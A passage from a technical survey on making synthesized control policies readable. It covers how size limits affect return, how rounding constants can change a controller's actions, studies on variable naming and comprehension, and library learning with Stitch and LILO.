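A size limit can also harm a controller in ways that its return doesn't reflect. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a master's seminar project, distilled a pole-balancing network into a decision tree with a maximum depth of 7. The tree could test the four usual variables and a fifth, which the paper calls pole urgency, equal to the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity.

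The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. The reward is one point for every step with the pole up, so the tree matched the network's perfect return. But the network held the pole almost still with small, smooth pushes, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right, and the pole swung back and forth.

This happens because each leaf holds a fixed force, and a tree of depth 7 has at most 128 leaves. Near the balance point, the right force is tiny and changes continuously. When no leaf has the right force, the program pushes too hard, the pole passes the balance point, and another leaf pushes it back. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could wear out real hardware and suggest smoothing the output with a filter. But the filter would give the controller a memory, so a reader could no longer work out the final force from the current state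 alone.

The size of these effects is uncertain. The paper gives no switching rate, and it reports that the pole swings about 0.5 radians to either side, which can't be right because an episode ends when the pole passes 0.209 radians. It also tests only one depth, so it doesn't show how much steadier a larger tree would be. A deeper tree may not be the best remedy, since a formula in each leaf, as in the ICCTs described earlier, lets the force change gradually.

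### Must a smaller program perform worse?

A size limit can force a trade-off between readability and performance. Any policy allowed under the limit is also allowed without it, so the best policy under the limit can never be better than the best policy overall, and it is sometimes much worse. For example, the solver proved that no tree of depth 2 scores above 0.34 on the largest Frozen Lake.

But the two best policies can also be equally good. At depth 3, trees came close to the optimum on 8 of the 13 tasks, and Vos and Verwer concluded that small environments involve no trade-off between performance and interpretability. That conclusion is too broad, because on the other five tasks the best depth-3 trees they found, by either method, scored only between about 0.50 and 0.80. Some of those gaps might close with more computing time, but nobody has shown that they would.

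Kohler and colleagues mention two more counterexamples from the literature. Linear policies have solved simulated robot tasks, and Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin proved that a small oblique tree can solve certain mazes perfectly. Kohler and colleagues object to the second example because the proof shows that the tree performs well but not that anyone can understand it.

A limit can even improve the resulting program, because the mathematical argument concerns the best policy that exists, and a search may not find that policy. In the racing experiments of Verma and colleagues, the search found a working program only after the sketch had narrowed the language. A limit can also act as regularization, preventing a model from fitting accidents in its training data. The cart-pole results support this explanation. The neural network did better than the two fuzzy rules on the learned model (1.83 against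 2.02, where lower is better) but worse on the actual simulation (2.83 against 2.72).

Kohler and colleagues suggest that regularization explains why only the more readable policies solved Pong. That is less certain, since their policies differed in kind as well as size. Trees tended to do better than the other kinds on Atari games, perhaps because a few thresholds on object positions suit those games. The policies that solved Pong may therefore have succeeded because they were trees rather than because they were small.

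Designers therefore have to measure how much a limit reduces return on each task. They can synthesize programs under several limits, test them in conditions the search did not use, and look for the point where loosening the limit stops improving return.

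## Rounding constants and coefficients

Even a short program can be full of numbers like −30.830 and 0.969. Rounding them shortens the text and makes the arithmetic easier, but it can change what the program does. "Rounding" can mean several different operations, and how much the program's behavior changes depends partly on which one the designer uses.

### Four operations called rounding

Suppose a search finds that a car should brake when `speed > 2.37*gap + 0.84`. With these invented numbers, a designer could end up with any of the following:

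| Operation | Rule that the reader sees | Rule that the controller runs |
|---|---|---|
| Showing fewer digits | `speed > 2*gap + 1` | `speed > 2.37*gap + 0.84` |
| Running the rounded numbers | `speed > 2*gap + 1` | The same |
| Searching a coarse grid | `speed > 2.5*gap + 0.5` | The same |
| Rounding, then re-tuning | `speed > 2*gap + 1.58` | The same |

In a coarse-grid search, the designer allows only certain values from the start (here, multiples of 0.5) and keeps the combination that performs best. INTERPRETER's weights of 1 and −1 are an extreme case. To round and re-tune, the designer fixes the coefficient of `gap` at 2 and then searches for the best constant. If the gap is usually about 2, a constant of 1.58 keeps the braking speed at that gap at 5.58, as in the original rule. Rounding both numbers lowers that speed to 5.

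Only showing fewer digits makes the text differ from the controller. A reader of the shortened rule would predict that the car brakes at a speed of 5.3 and a gap of 2, but it would not. A proof about the printed rule wouldn't apply to the controller either, and an engineer who copied the rule into another machine would install an untested program.

Published listings can have this problem. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, print a pole-balancing program that achieved the maximum score of 500:

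```
if -0.16 - 0.31*position - 2.1*velocity - 6.6*angle
         - 2.3*angular_velocity > 0:
    left
else:
    right
```

Their training method adjusts numbers in many tiny steps, which rarely produces values with only two significant digits, so the numbers in the listing are probably rounded. If so, the score was measured with the unrounded numbers. Researchers can avoid this doubt by running the listing exactly as they print it.

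### When rounding can change an action

Consider a test w·s > b, where s is the list of state variables, w is the list of their coefficients, w·s is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. Rounding to the nearest multiple of d moves each number by at most d/2. If it moves the coefficient wᵢ by eᵢ and the constant b by f, the margin w·s − b changes by

e₁s₁ + e₂s₂ + … + eₙsₙ − f

The size of this change is at most (d/2)(1 + |s₁| + … + |sₙ|). Rounding can therefore change the result of the test only in states where

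|w·s − b| ≤ (d/2)(1 + |s₁| + … + |sₙ|)

In every other state, the margin is too large for rounding to reverse its sign. The bound is for the worst case, in which all the errors add up in the same direction, so the action also stays the same in many states inside the band.

The band is wider when a test has more variables or when their values are large. If a pressure reading is 300, for example, rounding its coefficient to one decimal place can shift the sum by up to 15. An axis-parallel test is much easier to check because it has only one number to round. Changing `speed > 3.14` to `speed > 3.1` changes the result only for speeds above 3.1 and up to 3.14.

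### Two ways to round the MountainCar program

The MountainCar program that Kohler and colleagues print shows that the order of the steps matters. Leaving coasting aside, recall that at position x and velocity v the right push beats the left push when

39.067v > 1.732x + 0.521, or v > 0.0443x + 0.0133

A designer could round the program's coefficients to one decimal place. The score for pushing left becomes 0.6 − 30.8v + 1.0x, and the score for pushing right becomes 0.1 + 8.2v − 0.8x. The program now pushes right when 39.0v > 1.8x + 0.5, nearly the same rule as before.

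Alternatively, the designer could solve for v first, which gives a more readable rule, and then round its numbers to one decimal place. Both 0.0443 and 0.0133 become zero, which leaves v > 0.

| Version | Push right when | Lowest velocity for a right push at x = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | v > 0.0443x + 0.0133 | −0.0088 |
| Program's coefficients rounded to one decimal | v > 0.0462x + 0.0128 | −0.0103 |
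| Solved rule rounded to one decimal | v > 0 | 0 |
| Solved rule rounded to one significant digit | v > 0.04x + 0.01 | −0.0100 |

The car usually starts at rest at about −0.5. There, the original program pushes right, but the rule v > 0 pushes left because zero is not greater than zero. The two rules differ whenever the car is at rest to the left of about −0.30.

The bound explains the difference. At rest at −0.5, the solved rule has a margin of only 0.0088, while rounding to one decimal place can shift it by up to 0.05 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.075. In the program, the gap between the two scores is 0.345. Rounding affects both scores, so the gap can shift by up to 2 × 0.075 = 0.15, which is too little to change the first action.

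Multiplying an inequality by 39 doesn't change its meaning, but it makes rounding to one decimal place 39 times more precise. Rounding to a fixed number of significant digits avoids this problem, as the last row of the table shows, and so does choosing a better unit. If V is the velocity in hundredths, solving the rule for V gives V > 4.43x + 1.33, which rounds to V > 4x + 1.

The rule v > 0 is also the easiest of the four to explain, since the car pushes right when it is moving right. It may even perform well, but only running all the versions would show how much return, if any, each one loses.

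### From changed actions to lost return

The number of states in which rounding changes the action is a poor guide to the loss. Hu and colleagues use a standard identity that shows why. For two programs that each choose one definite action in every state, it becomes

J(rounded) − J(original) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Q(s, new action) − Q(s, old action) ]

J is a program's discounted return, and Q(s, a) is the discounted return from taking action a in state s and then following the original program. The average E is over the states the rounded program visits, giving later visits less weight. A state where rounding doesn't change the action contributes nothing.

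Suppose γ is 0.99, so the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, and each changed action loses half a point. If the rounded program spends 1% of its discounted time in the affected states, it loses 100 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 points. If the changed action keeps it in those states for 60% of its discounted time, it loses 30 points.

Rounding could change many actions, because a balanced pole stays close to the boundary between pushing left and pushing right for most of an episode. The loss in performance may still be negligible, since a slightly wrong push does little harm and the next one can correct it.

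A robot might drive to its charger and latch on when `distance < 0.04`. Rounding the threshold to one decimal place turns it into 0.0, so the robot never latches on. The change affects only the last few centimetres of the approach, so a designer who checks the rounded program on randomly chosen states could easily miss the error. Running complete episodes would reveal it, because every successful trip has to end in those few centimetres.

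### Points for defendants and patients

Researchers have studied rounding more thoroughly in scoring rules, which people use to add up points for a patient, a borrower or a defendant. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2017), in *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, propose a recipe with three steps: select a few variables, fit their coefficients, and then rescale and round them. If the largest allowed weight is M, the new weight for a coefficient βⱼ is

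wⱼ = round( M · βⱼ / largest |β| )

The main example is a rule for deciding whether to release a defendant before trial without bail. The rule assigns 0 to 10 points for each factor. A defendant aged 31 to 50 gets 2 points, and two missed court dates add 8. The total of 10 is below the threshold of 10.5, so the rule recommends release. A 19-year-old with one missed date gets 8 + 6 = 14 points and would have to post bail.

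Judges released 69% of defendants without bail, and the rule would release 84%. Jung and colleagues estimated that the share of all defendants who fail to appear would rise only from 13.3% to 13.6%. They had to estimate this because nobody can observe what a defendant would have done under a different decision.

Their tests on 22 public datasets show the effect of rounding itself more clearly. The tests measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Limiting weights to whole numbers from −3 to 3 lowered average AUC by less than one percentage point compared with unrounded weights on the same number of variables.

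Jung and colleagues explain this tolerance by treating the simplification as random noise in the score. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution and r is the variance of the noise divided by the variance within a class, then

new AUC = Φ( Φ⁻¹(old AUC) / √(1 + r) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An AUC of 0.90 falls to about 0.89 when r is 0.1, and to about 0.82 when r is 1. The AUC therefore drops little under mild rounding but can drop much more under severe rounding.

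Rescaling is an essential part of the recipe. Take a rule with three yes-or-no variables, each 0 or 1:

0.4a + 0.4b + 0.4c > 0.5

The rule 0.4a + 0.4b + 0.4c > 0.5, where each variable is 0 or 1, is true when at least two variables are 1. Rounding the coefficients directly turns all three into zero, so the rule is never true. If the designer first divides everything by 0.4, the rule becomes a + b + c > 1.25, and rounding 1.25 to 1 doesn't change when it is true.

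This recipe suits variables that are 0 or 1, as most are in these scoring rules, but control variables often have very different scales. With M = 10, the recipe gives velocity a weight of 10 and position a weight of zero in the MountainCar boundary, because velocities are small and need a large coefficient to matter. The designer therefore has to put the variables on similar scales before applying the recipe.

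### When simple rounding is not enough

*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) searches directly over small whole-number coefficients. Its method minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty for every nonzero coefficient, and can prove that no better coefficients exist within the limits set on them. If the result is proven optimal but still poor, the designer knows that the limits are too tight. With simple rounding, a poor result could be due to either the limits or the rounding.

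They also describe a method that needs less computation and rounds one number at a time. At each step, it tries rounding every remaining number up and down and keeps the change that gives the best result. With 11 numbers, this takes 22 trials, then 20, and so on, 132 in total. Trying every combination would take 2¹¹ = 2,048. The method can then adjust one whole number at a time until no single change helps. A designer of control programs could do the same using return as the measure, although every trial would require simulated episodes.

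Extra computation doesn't always improve accuracy. Jung and colleagues compared their rounding method with SLIM, an earlier method that searches over whole numbers, and allowed SLIM up to six hours per model. Both averaged 86% accuracy on the 22 datasets.

Ustun and Rudin warn mainly about damage to calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should have the outcome. Rounding and rescaling can upset this match even if they barely change the ranking of patients. *FasterRisk* (2022) points out that a classifier is different because training optimizes it for only one decision point.

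A test in a control program resembles a classifier, since it matters only which side of the threshold a value falls on. A formula that sets a steering angle is more like a risk score, because every change in its output affects the steering. Designers should therefore round formulas in leaves more carefully than tests. However, classifiers and risk scores have no feedback, so these results can't show how a rounding error builds up over an episode.

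### Rounding while the controller learns

*Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) tests low-precision numbers on control tasks, but in neural networks rather than readable programs. The aim was to fit controllers onto small, low-power chips. A 2-bit weight can take only four values, and a 3-bit weight can take eight.

The researchers ran the networks with rounded weights throughout training. Rounding poses the same problem for gradient descent as the sudden choices in an ICCT, so they calculated each update as if there were no rounding.

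For each of five simulated robots, the next table gives the settings they selected as matching a network with full-precision numbers:

| Robot | Bits per weight | Bits per input | Nodes per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Walker2d | 2 | 3 | 128 |
| Ant | 2 | 3 | 64 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 8 | 256 |
| Hopper | 2 | 6 | 16 |

"Matching" is a loose standard: the average return only had to be within one standard deviation of the full-precision average across ten training runs. For Hopper, that average was about 2,700 with a standard deviation of about 700, so a controller could lose a quarter of the return and still match.

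Rounding the inputs generally did more damage than rounding the internal weights, especially on HalfCheetah. Kresse and Lampert suggest that coarse inputs make similar states indistinguishable, while the later layers hold the same information in several places and can tolerate more error. A program with ten constants probably has little of that redundancy, so it may not tolerate such coarse rounding.

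Rounding after training tends to be riskier. Kresse and Lampert cite an experiment on a real inverted pendulum in which 4-bit weights largely preserved a trained controller's return, but 3 bits or fewer lost much of it. Similarly, simplifying the tests in ICCTs during training instead of afterwards avoided a large loss of performance. For control programs, this favours searching a coarse grid, or re-tuning after rounding, over only rounding the finished program.

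### Longer numbers can raise the return

Language models tend to write plausible code with badly chosen constants. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the program's structure and a separate optimizer to tune its numbers. The software replaces every number in a program with an adjustable parameter. The optimizer then makes random changes to the parameters for 100 rounds and keeps those that raise the return. The best programs go back to the language model as examples to improve on.

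| Task | Return without tuning | Return with tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 533 | 591 |
| Ball in cup | 575 | 755 |
| Cheetah | 159.1 | 252 |
| Quadruped | 62.1 | 181.3 |
| Unitree A1 | 33.8 | 152.5 |

The searches with and without tuning were given the same amount of time. Tuning helped on every task, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of the constants. Tuning also changed which programs the language model was given to build on, so the final programs can differ in structure too. The language model had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might produce better numbers without tuning.

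The tuned constants are harder to interpret. In the pendulum program, one test is `np.abs(x1) > np.pi / 6.512`, where `x1` is the angle from upright. The threshold is about 0.482 radians, close to the 0.5 radians within which the task gives a reward. Rounding it to 0.5 would let a reader connect the test to the goal at once. The action would change only at angles between the two values, but someone would have to run the program to learn whether that change matters.

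Rounding can't fix every odd constant. The ball-in-cup program checks whether one absolute distance is greater than −12.071 and later whether another is greater than −7.763. Absolute values are never negative, so both tests are always true. Rounding −12.071 to −12 would shorten the first test, but it would still always be true.

The tuning software could also help produce programs with rounder numbers. A designer could fix one constant at a round value, let the optimizer adjust the others, and keep the change if the return stays about as high. Four of the five final programs that Bosio and colleagues print have fewer than ten parameters, so it would be practical to test each parameter in turn.

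### Whether rounder numbers help a reader

The results above measure how well rounded rules and controllers perform, not how easily people read them. Jung and colleagues argue that people can apply their rules mentally, and Ustun and Rudin say point systems are widely used because decision-makers often find them easy to use and understand. Both claims are plausible, but point systems also have few variables and a familiar layout, so we can't tell from their popularity how much the round numbers help readability.

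The measured benefit of rounding depends on the proxy used for readability. The formula that Virgolin and colleagues fitted to their survey counts a constant as one symbol, however many digits it has. Changing 30.830 to 31 therefore doesn't affect the score, and rounding improves it only when a coefficient becomes 1 or 0, so that the designer can delete the coefficient or its whole term. Kohler and colleagues instead measure size in bytes, which falls with every digit removed.

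The benefit of rounding probably depends on the reader's task. Calculating an output by hand should be faster with 31 than with 30.830, but someone explaining the strategy may care more about recognizing the numbers. For instance, rounding 9.81 to 10 makes multiplication easier but hides that the constant is the acceleration due to gravity.

An experimenter could test directly whether shorter constants make a program easier to read by giving one group a program with long constants and another group the same program with short ones, then asking both groups about states in which the two versions take the same action. Any difference in accuracy or response time would then come from the constants alone.

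### Choosing one program from a blend

Some synthesis methods end with a step that resembles rounding but can do far more damage. During training, the method that Qiu and Zhu introduced in 2022 blends candidate programs of different depths and assigns each a probability. If two programs have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, both influence every action. After training, the method keeps only the most probable program. This in effect rounds 0.6 to 1 and 0.4 to 0, which deletes the second program along with all its tests and constants.

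Hu and colleagues measured the return before and after this step. They then trained the surviving program further, as the original method does, and compared the result with DiPRL, their own variant:

| Task | Blend | One program extracted | After further training | DiPRL program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| MountainCar | −172.50 | −178.58 | −171.83 | −110.79 |
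| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250.36 | −848.84 | −443.80 | 723.88 |
| Pusher2D | −82.44 | −102.65 | −80.36 | −78.62 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363.44 | −506.32 | −223.58 | 220.25 |

Extraction lowered the average return on all five tasks. Further training made up for the loss on DoorKey, MountainCar and Pusher2D, but not on the other two. Each average covers only three runs, and on some tasks the runs varied widely. On MountainCar, extraction lowered the average return by only 6 points, so most of DiPRL's advantage there must come from better training rather than from avoiding that loss.

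This step both chooses a structure and replaces the method's blended `if` tests with ordinary ones. On HalfCheetah Hurdle, the blend had already settled almost entirely on one structure, but the return still fell by about 1,100 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the change in how the program's tests and actions behave. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the loss on the other tasks comes from deleting programs.

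DiPRL makes the choice gradually by adding a penalty on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p · log p

Two programs have an entropy of 0.69 when their probabilities are equal and 0.06 when their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. Hu and colleagues prove that the probability deleted at extraction can't exceed the entropy, so extraction deletes little when the entropy is low.

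The penalty can also force a decision too soon. On DoorKey, the average return was 0.61 with a target of zero entropy and 0.95 with a small positive target. A weak penalty can leave the decision too late. In one version with a small fixed penalty, the DoorKey return fell from 0.94 to 0.70 at extraction. DiPRL therefore adjusts the strength of the penalty during training. Even so, its single program scored 220 on Ant CrossMaze, while the blend scored 363.

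## Naming intermediate values and subprograms

Rounding shortens the numbers in a formula, but the reader still has to work out what the formula is for. Naming its parts can help. Naming can mean three different changes to a program, which affect readers and the search in different ways.

### Splitting, naming and reusing

Here is an invented rule for a car approaching an obstacle:

```python
if gap - speed**2 / 12 < 5:
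    action = "brake"
```

A designer could split the condition into steps:

```python
t1 = speed**2 / 12
t2 = gap - t1
if t2 < 5:
    action = "brake"
```

The designer could then give the steps meaningful names:

```python
stopping_distance = speed**2 / 12
spare_distance = gap - stopping_distance
if spare_distance < 5:
    action = "brake"
```

At 18 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, the stopping distance is 27 metres, leaving 3 metres, so all three versions brake. They also behave identically in every other state. Splitting a calculation into named values doesn't change the program's behaviour as long as the program recalculates each value whenever the state changes. If a designer sets `clear = front_is_clear()` before a `while clear:` loop and doesn't update it inside the loop, the robot will keep trying to move after it reaches the wall.

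The designer can also turn `spare_distance` into a function that the search can call when it builds other programs. This changes which programs the search finds, whereas splitting and naming only change the text of a finished program. With the function available, the search may find a policy that it would hardly ever have assembled from speeds, gaps and arithmetic.

### Six functions called foo

Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021), in *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, tested splitting and naming separately. They wrote six short mathematical functions in Python, each in three versions. These are the versions of the function that calculates variance, with `values` and `v` here in place of the original names for the list and its elements:

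```python
# One expression
def foo(values):
    return sum((v - (sum(values) / len(values)))**2 for v in values) / len(values)

# Split, with meaningless names
def foo(values):
    tmp1 = len(values)
    tmp2 = sum(values) / tmp1
    return sum((v - tmp2)**2 for v in values) / tmp1

# Split, with meaningful names
def foo(values):
    n = len(values)
    mean = sum(values) / n
    return sum((v - mean)**2 for v in values) / n
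```

Every function was named `foo`, and participants had to suggest a better name. Each participant saw one randomly chosen version of each function. Of the 113 people who answered at least one question, 93 completed all six, and more than half had programmed at work for three years or longer. The researchers graded the suggestions against a list of required concepts. For the function above, they accepted "variance" and "standard deviation", but not "average squared distance".

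The next table compares the single expression with the version that has meaningful names:

| Function | Correct, one expression | Change with meaningful names (percentage points) | Median time, one expression (seconds) | Change with meaningful names (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | 94.7% | −0.8 | 51 | +10 |
| Check for a prime number | 85.7% | +1.1 | 41 | −6 |
| Variance | 64.7% | +3.0 | 81 | −17 |
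| Sum an arithmetic series | 52.8% | +4.4 | 102 | −7 |
| Check whether two lines are parallel | 61.1% | +12.7 | 123 | −27 |
| Check for a right-angled triangle | 31.0% | +41.8 | 123 | −44 |

Names made almost no difference to the easy functions but a very large difference to the hardest. The sorting function even got slightly worse with names. Its named version stored a single comparison as `isGreater` and tested it on the next line, which Cates and colleagues later judged artificial. A control program with `too_fast = speed > 3` followed by `if too_fast:` may gain just as little.

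The rise in correct answers was statistically significant by itself only for the triangle function. The difference was highly significant when the researchers pooled the answers for all six functions (p = 0.002), but they acknowledge that one function accounts for most of it. They also reported a significant result from a test that ranks the six changes by size. That result is borderline, because with five gains and one loss, the smallest of the six changes, the exact p-value is 0.031 for a one-sided test and 0.063 for a two-sided one.

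Using intermediate variables with meaningless names helped only for the triangle. It lowered the success rate for the arithmetic series and the parallel lines, and participants took slightly longer on three of the functions. Cates and colleagues concluded that programmers should generally use intermediate variables if they name them well.

Ordinary mathematical functions differ from controllers in that a programmer already has a word for variance but probably has none for the strategy of a synthesized policy. The task may also have favoured the named versions, because a variable called `mean` hints at the answer "variance". Someone predicting a controller's next action can't use that kind of hint. Participants could also skip questions, so the answers about the harder functions may come mostly from the stronger programmers.

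Better names would make the MountainCar program only partly clearer. It is already split into steps, but they have the meaningless names `y0`, `y1` and `y2`. Renaming them `left_score`, `coast_score` and `right_score` would save the reader from remembering which is which. But the strategy depends on comparing the velocity with a threshold, and no line calculates that comparison. The designer would have to rearrange the program before the comparison could be given a name.

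Some expressions have no good name. The fertilizer program subtracts a number of days from an amount of nitrogen, and any short name for the result would either repeat the formula or imply a meaning the result doesn't have. If a designer can't find an accurate name for a value, the program itself may have a problem.

### Real names that did worse than single letters

A name that suggests the wrong meaning can do more damage than `tmp1`. Avidan and Feitelson (2017), in *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, asked nine professional developers to explain six methods from widely used Java packages. The name of the method itself was always hidden. For each method, one group saw the original variable names. The other group first saw every variable as a single letter, then received the real names in two stages. The table gives the time each group needed:

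| Method | Original names | Single letters at first |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse` | 2.5–8 minutes | 7–19 minutes |
| `indexOfAny` | 2–7 minutes | 12.5–22 minutes |
| `substringsBetween` | 6–15 minutes | 15–18 minutes |
| `repeat` | 3.5–6.5 minutes | 5–11 minutes |
| `replaceChars` | 4.5–10 minutes, but 2 of 4 answers wrong | 8–12 minutes, all correct |
| `abbreviateMiddle` | One wrong answer; one person gave up after 21 minutes | About the same time, all correct |

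The original names saved a lot of time on the first three methods but misled people on the last two. `replaceChars` swaps individual characters, so that every "a" might become "x" and every "b" become "y". Its variable names, `searchChars` and `replaceChars`, made it look like it replaced one piece of text with another. Three of the four people who saw those names said early on that the purpose was quite clear and that they only needed to confirm it, and two of the three never changed their minds. In `abbreviateMiddle`, a variable named as a "target string" actually held a number.

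These results suggest that bad names cause errors because readers form a theory from the name before they have read the code, then look for confirmation. The groups were too small to show how often this happens. Avidan and Feitelson had not set out to find bad names, yet half of the methods they studied had problematic ones. Synthesized programs can have bad names too. The scheduling program described earlier has a variable called "machine load balance" that rises as the loads become less balanced.

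### New concepts can slow a reader down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) found that naming parts of a rule made people slower. They wrote sets of rules for predicting which foods or medicines would suit an alien, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A typical rule recommends dairy or vegetables if the weather is rainy and the alien is grumpy, or if the alien is calm.

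In three tasks, participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked one that the researchers supplied, and judged whether changing one fact would alter the result. The researchers recruited 150 people online for each of six experiments and analysed the answers of the 52 to 70 per experiment who passed the practice questions.

Some rule sets contained one, three or five extra concepts, meaning combinations of conditions that appeared more than once. Half of these rule sets defined each concept on a line of its own and then referred to it by name. The others wrote out the conditions wherever they applied. Further experiments varied the number of lines, the length of each rule's output and the number of times that a condition reappeared. The table gives the estimated effect on response time in the two domains, medicine first and then food:

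| Change to the rules | Added time (seconds) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept | 6.0 and 5.9 | In both domains |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 13.0 and 7.9 | In both domains |
| One more line | 1.2 and 1.0 | In one of the two |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 and 1.6 | In one of the two |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 and 0.9 | In neither |

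None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably showed up as extra time. Participants were faster with a few long lines than with a larger number of simpler lines, although the researchers had expected named concepts to help.

This result seems to contradict that of Cates and colleagues, whose participants generally did better with meaningful names. The tasks may partly explain the difference. Names give readers the overview they need to say what a function is for, but working out the result for a single case requires evaluating every relevant condition, and a named concept makes the reader look in two places. Lage and colleagues also designed their questions so that the answer depended on every concept, so participants could not skip a definition, whereas someone who reads `mean` in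 a familiar program can usually skip the line that calculates it.

A concept that combines facts about an imaginary alien doesn't match anything the reader already knows, so its name may work more like `tmp1` than like `mean`. If so, the two studies largely agree, because meaningless names also slowed some readers in the Python experiment. This suggests that names in control programs are more likely to help a reader explain a strategy than trace one action, and that they help most when they refer to something the reader knows from the task.

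### A helper rule called p1

Researchers have also tested helper rules of the kind that a learning algorithm invents. The field of inductive logic programming develops algorithms that learn logical rules from examples. Some of these algorithms invent new terms, a step known as predicate invention. For example, an algorithm that knows only the words "father" and "mother" might learn these rules for "grandparent":

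```
p(A,C)  :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma between conditions means "and". The invented term `p1` means "parent", but the algorithm can't derive that name, so it uses a placeholder. Without `p1`, the program would need four rules, one for each combination of fathers and mothers. Defining great-grandparents would take eight rules instead of three.

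Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, gave 78 students Prolog rules for four family relations and asked seven questions about each relation. All the students had taken a Prolog course. Some saw the familiar words `father` and `mother` in the rules, while others saw `q1` and `q2`. For two of the relations, each student's rules included the helper `p1`.

Familiar words made the rules easier to understand, but the helper generally did not. Its clearest benefit was for the great-grandparent relation, where it shortens the rules most. Even there, the benefit appeared only among students who saw `q1` and `q2` and answered the questions before trying to name the relation. The estimated gain was about 1.6 questions out of seven and was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

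The helper was always called `p1`, even when the other words were familiar, so the experiment did not test a helper with a good name. Students who correctly named a relation got more questions about it right. For "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 out of 7, compared with 3.08 for those who named it incorrectly. But asking students to think of a name first didn't improve their answers. Muggleton and colleagues note that working through the questions may instead have helped students recognize the relation.

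### How a search builds its own library

In the examples so far, a person decided which parts of a program to separate out. Library learning automates that choice across a whole collection of programs:

1. The search solves as many tasks as it can with the original language.
2. A compression algorithm looks for fragments that recur in the solutions.
3. The algorithm stores the most useful fragments as functions and rewrites the solutions to call them.
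4. The search tries the tasks again, using the new functions as if they were ordinary commands.

The cycle can then repeat. Two fragments that differ in only one place, such as `repeat 3 times move` and `repeat 5 times move`, can become one function that takes the number as an argument.

*LILO*, a system that Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *LILO*, built on this cycle, chooses the function f that minimizes

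(size of f) + (total size of all the solutions after rewriting them with f)

If a fragment has k symbols and occurs n times, replacing each occurrence with a one-symbol call removes n(k − 1) symbols, and storing the definition adds k. Suppose a search solves three Karel tasks with programs totaling 40 symbols, not counting punctuation and words like `do`. The fragment `while frontIsClear do move; turnLeft` has four symbols. If it occurs six times, naming it shortens the total by 6 × 3 − 4 = 14 symbols, to 26.

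A shorter program is also easier to find. Suppose the language has 10 symbols and any of them can appear anywhere. Using the four-symbol fragment twice takes eight symbols, and there are 100 million sequences of that length. If the fragment is stored as an eleventh symbol, the same program takes two symbols, and there are only 121 sequences to search. But the extra symbol also raises the number of eight-symbol sequences to about 214 million, so a program of that length that doesn't use the new function takes roughly twice as long to find. A library of functions that are rarely useful can therefore slow the search down.

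Finding good fragments was slow until *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch. Stitch builds candidate functions from the language's own commands and checks them against the stored programs before they are complete, so it can discard poor ones early. It runs 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the compression step in DreamCoder, an earlier system that took more than two months of processor time to learn a single domain. Stitch usually finishes within seconds, so LILO can rebuild its whole library in every cycle and drop functions that no longer look useful.

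### What LILO's library did for the search

LILO uses a language model to propose programs, then runs a systematic search that tries likely programs first. Stitch extracts new functions from the programs, and a language model reads examples of how programs use each function and writes a name and short description for it. For example, Stitch extracted an expression that matches any vowel and labelled it `fn_42`, and the language model renamed it `vowel_regex`.

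Grand and colleagues compared versions of the system on three sets of tasks. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Version | Editing text | Reasoning about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model with anonymous functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model with named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
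| Language model and systematic search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO: language model, systematic search and named functions | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

Anonymous functions made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. Adding names and descriptions recovered most of the loss on scenes, less than half on text editing and none on drawing. Even with names, the language model solved no more tasks than it had without a library. The library helped only when combined with systematic search, and mainly on drawing, where the gain of 11 points is uncertain because results varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 22 points).

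A second experiment gives clearer evidence that stored functions help a search. The researchers kept each library fixed and ran the same systematic search with no language model. The search solved 22% of the text tasks, 29% of the scene tasks and 1% of the drawing tasks with only the original commands, and 64%, 93% and 41% with LILO's library. This search doesn't read names, so the difference comes from the code inside the functions.

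These experiments measure how names help a language model, which is at best a proxy for how they help people. The model's trouble with `fn_42` resembles some programmers' trouble with `tmp1`, but Grand and colleagues inspected the names themselves to judge their value to people and did not test readers.

None of the three kinds of task involves control. In policies, a compression algorithm could also pick out useless code, because it counts how often a fragment occurs, not whether it does anything. The repaired FourCorner program from the LEAPS experiment contains more than twenty right turns in a row. Four right turns leave the robot facing the way it started, but the algorithm would still score them highly as a candidate for a function. A designer should therefore remove dead code and pointless actions before building a library.

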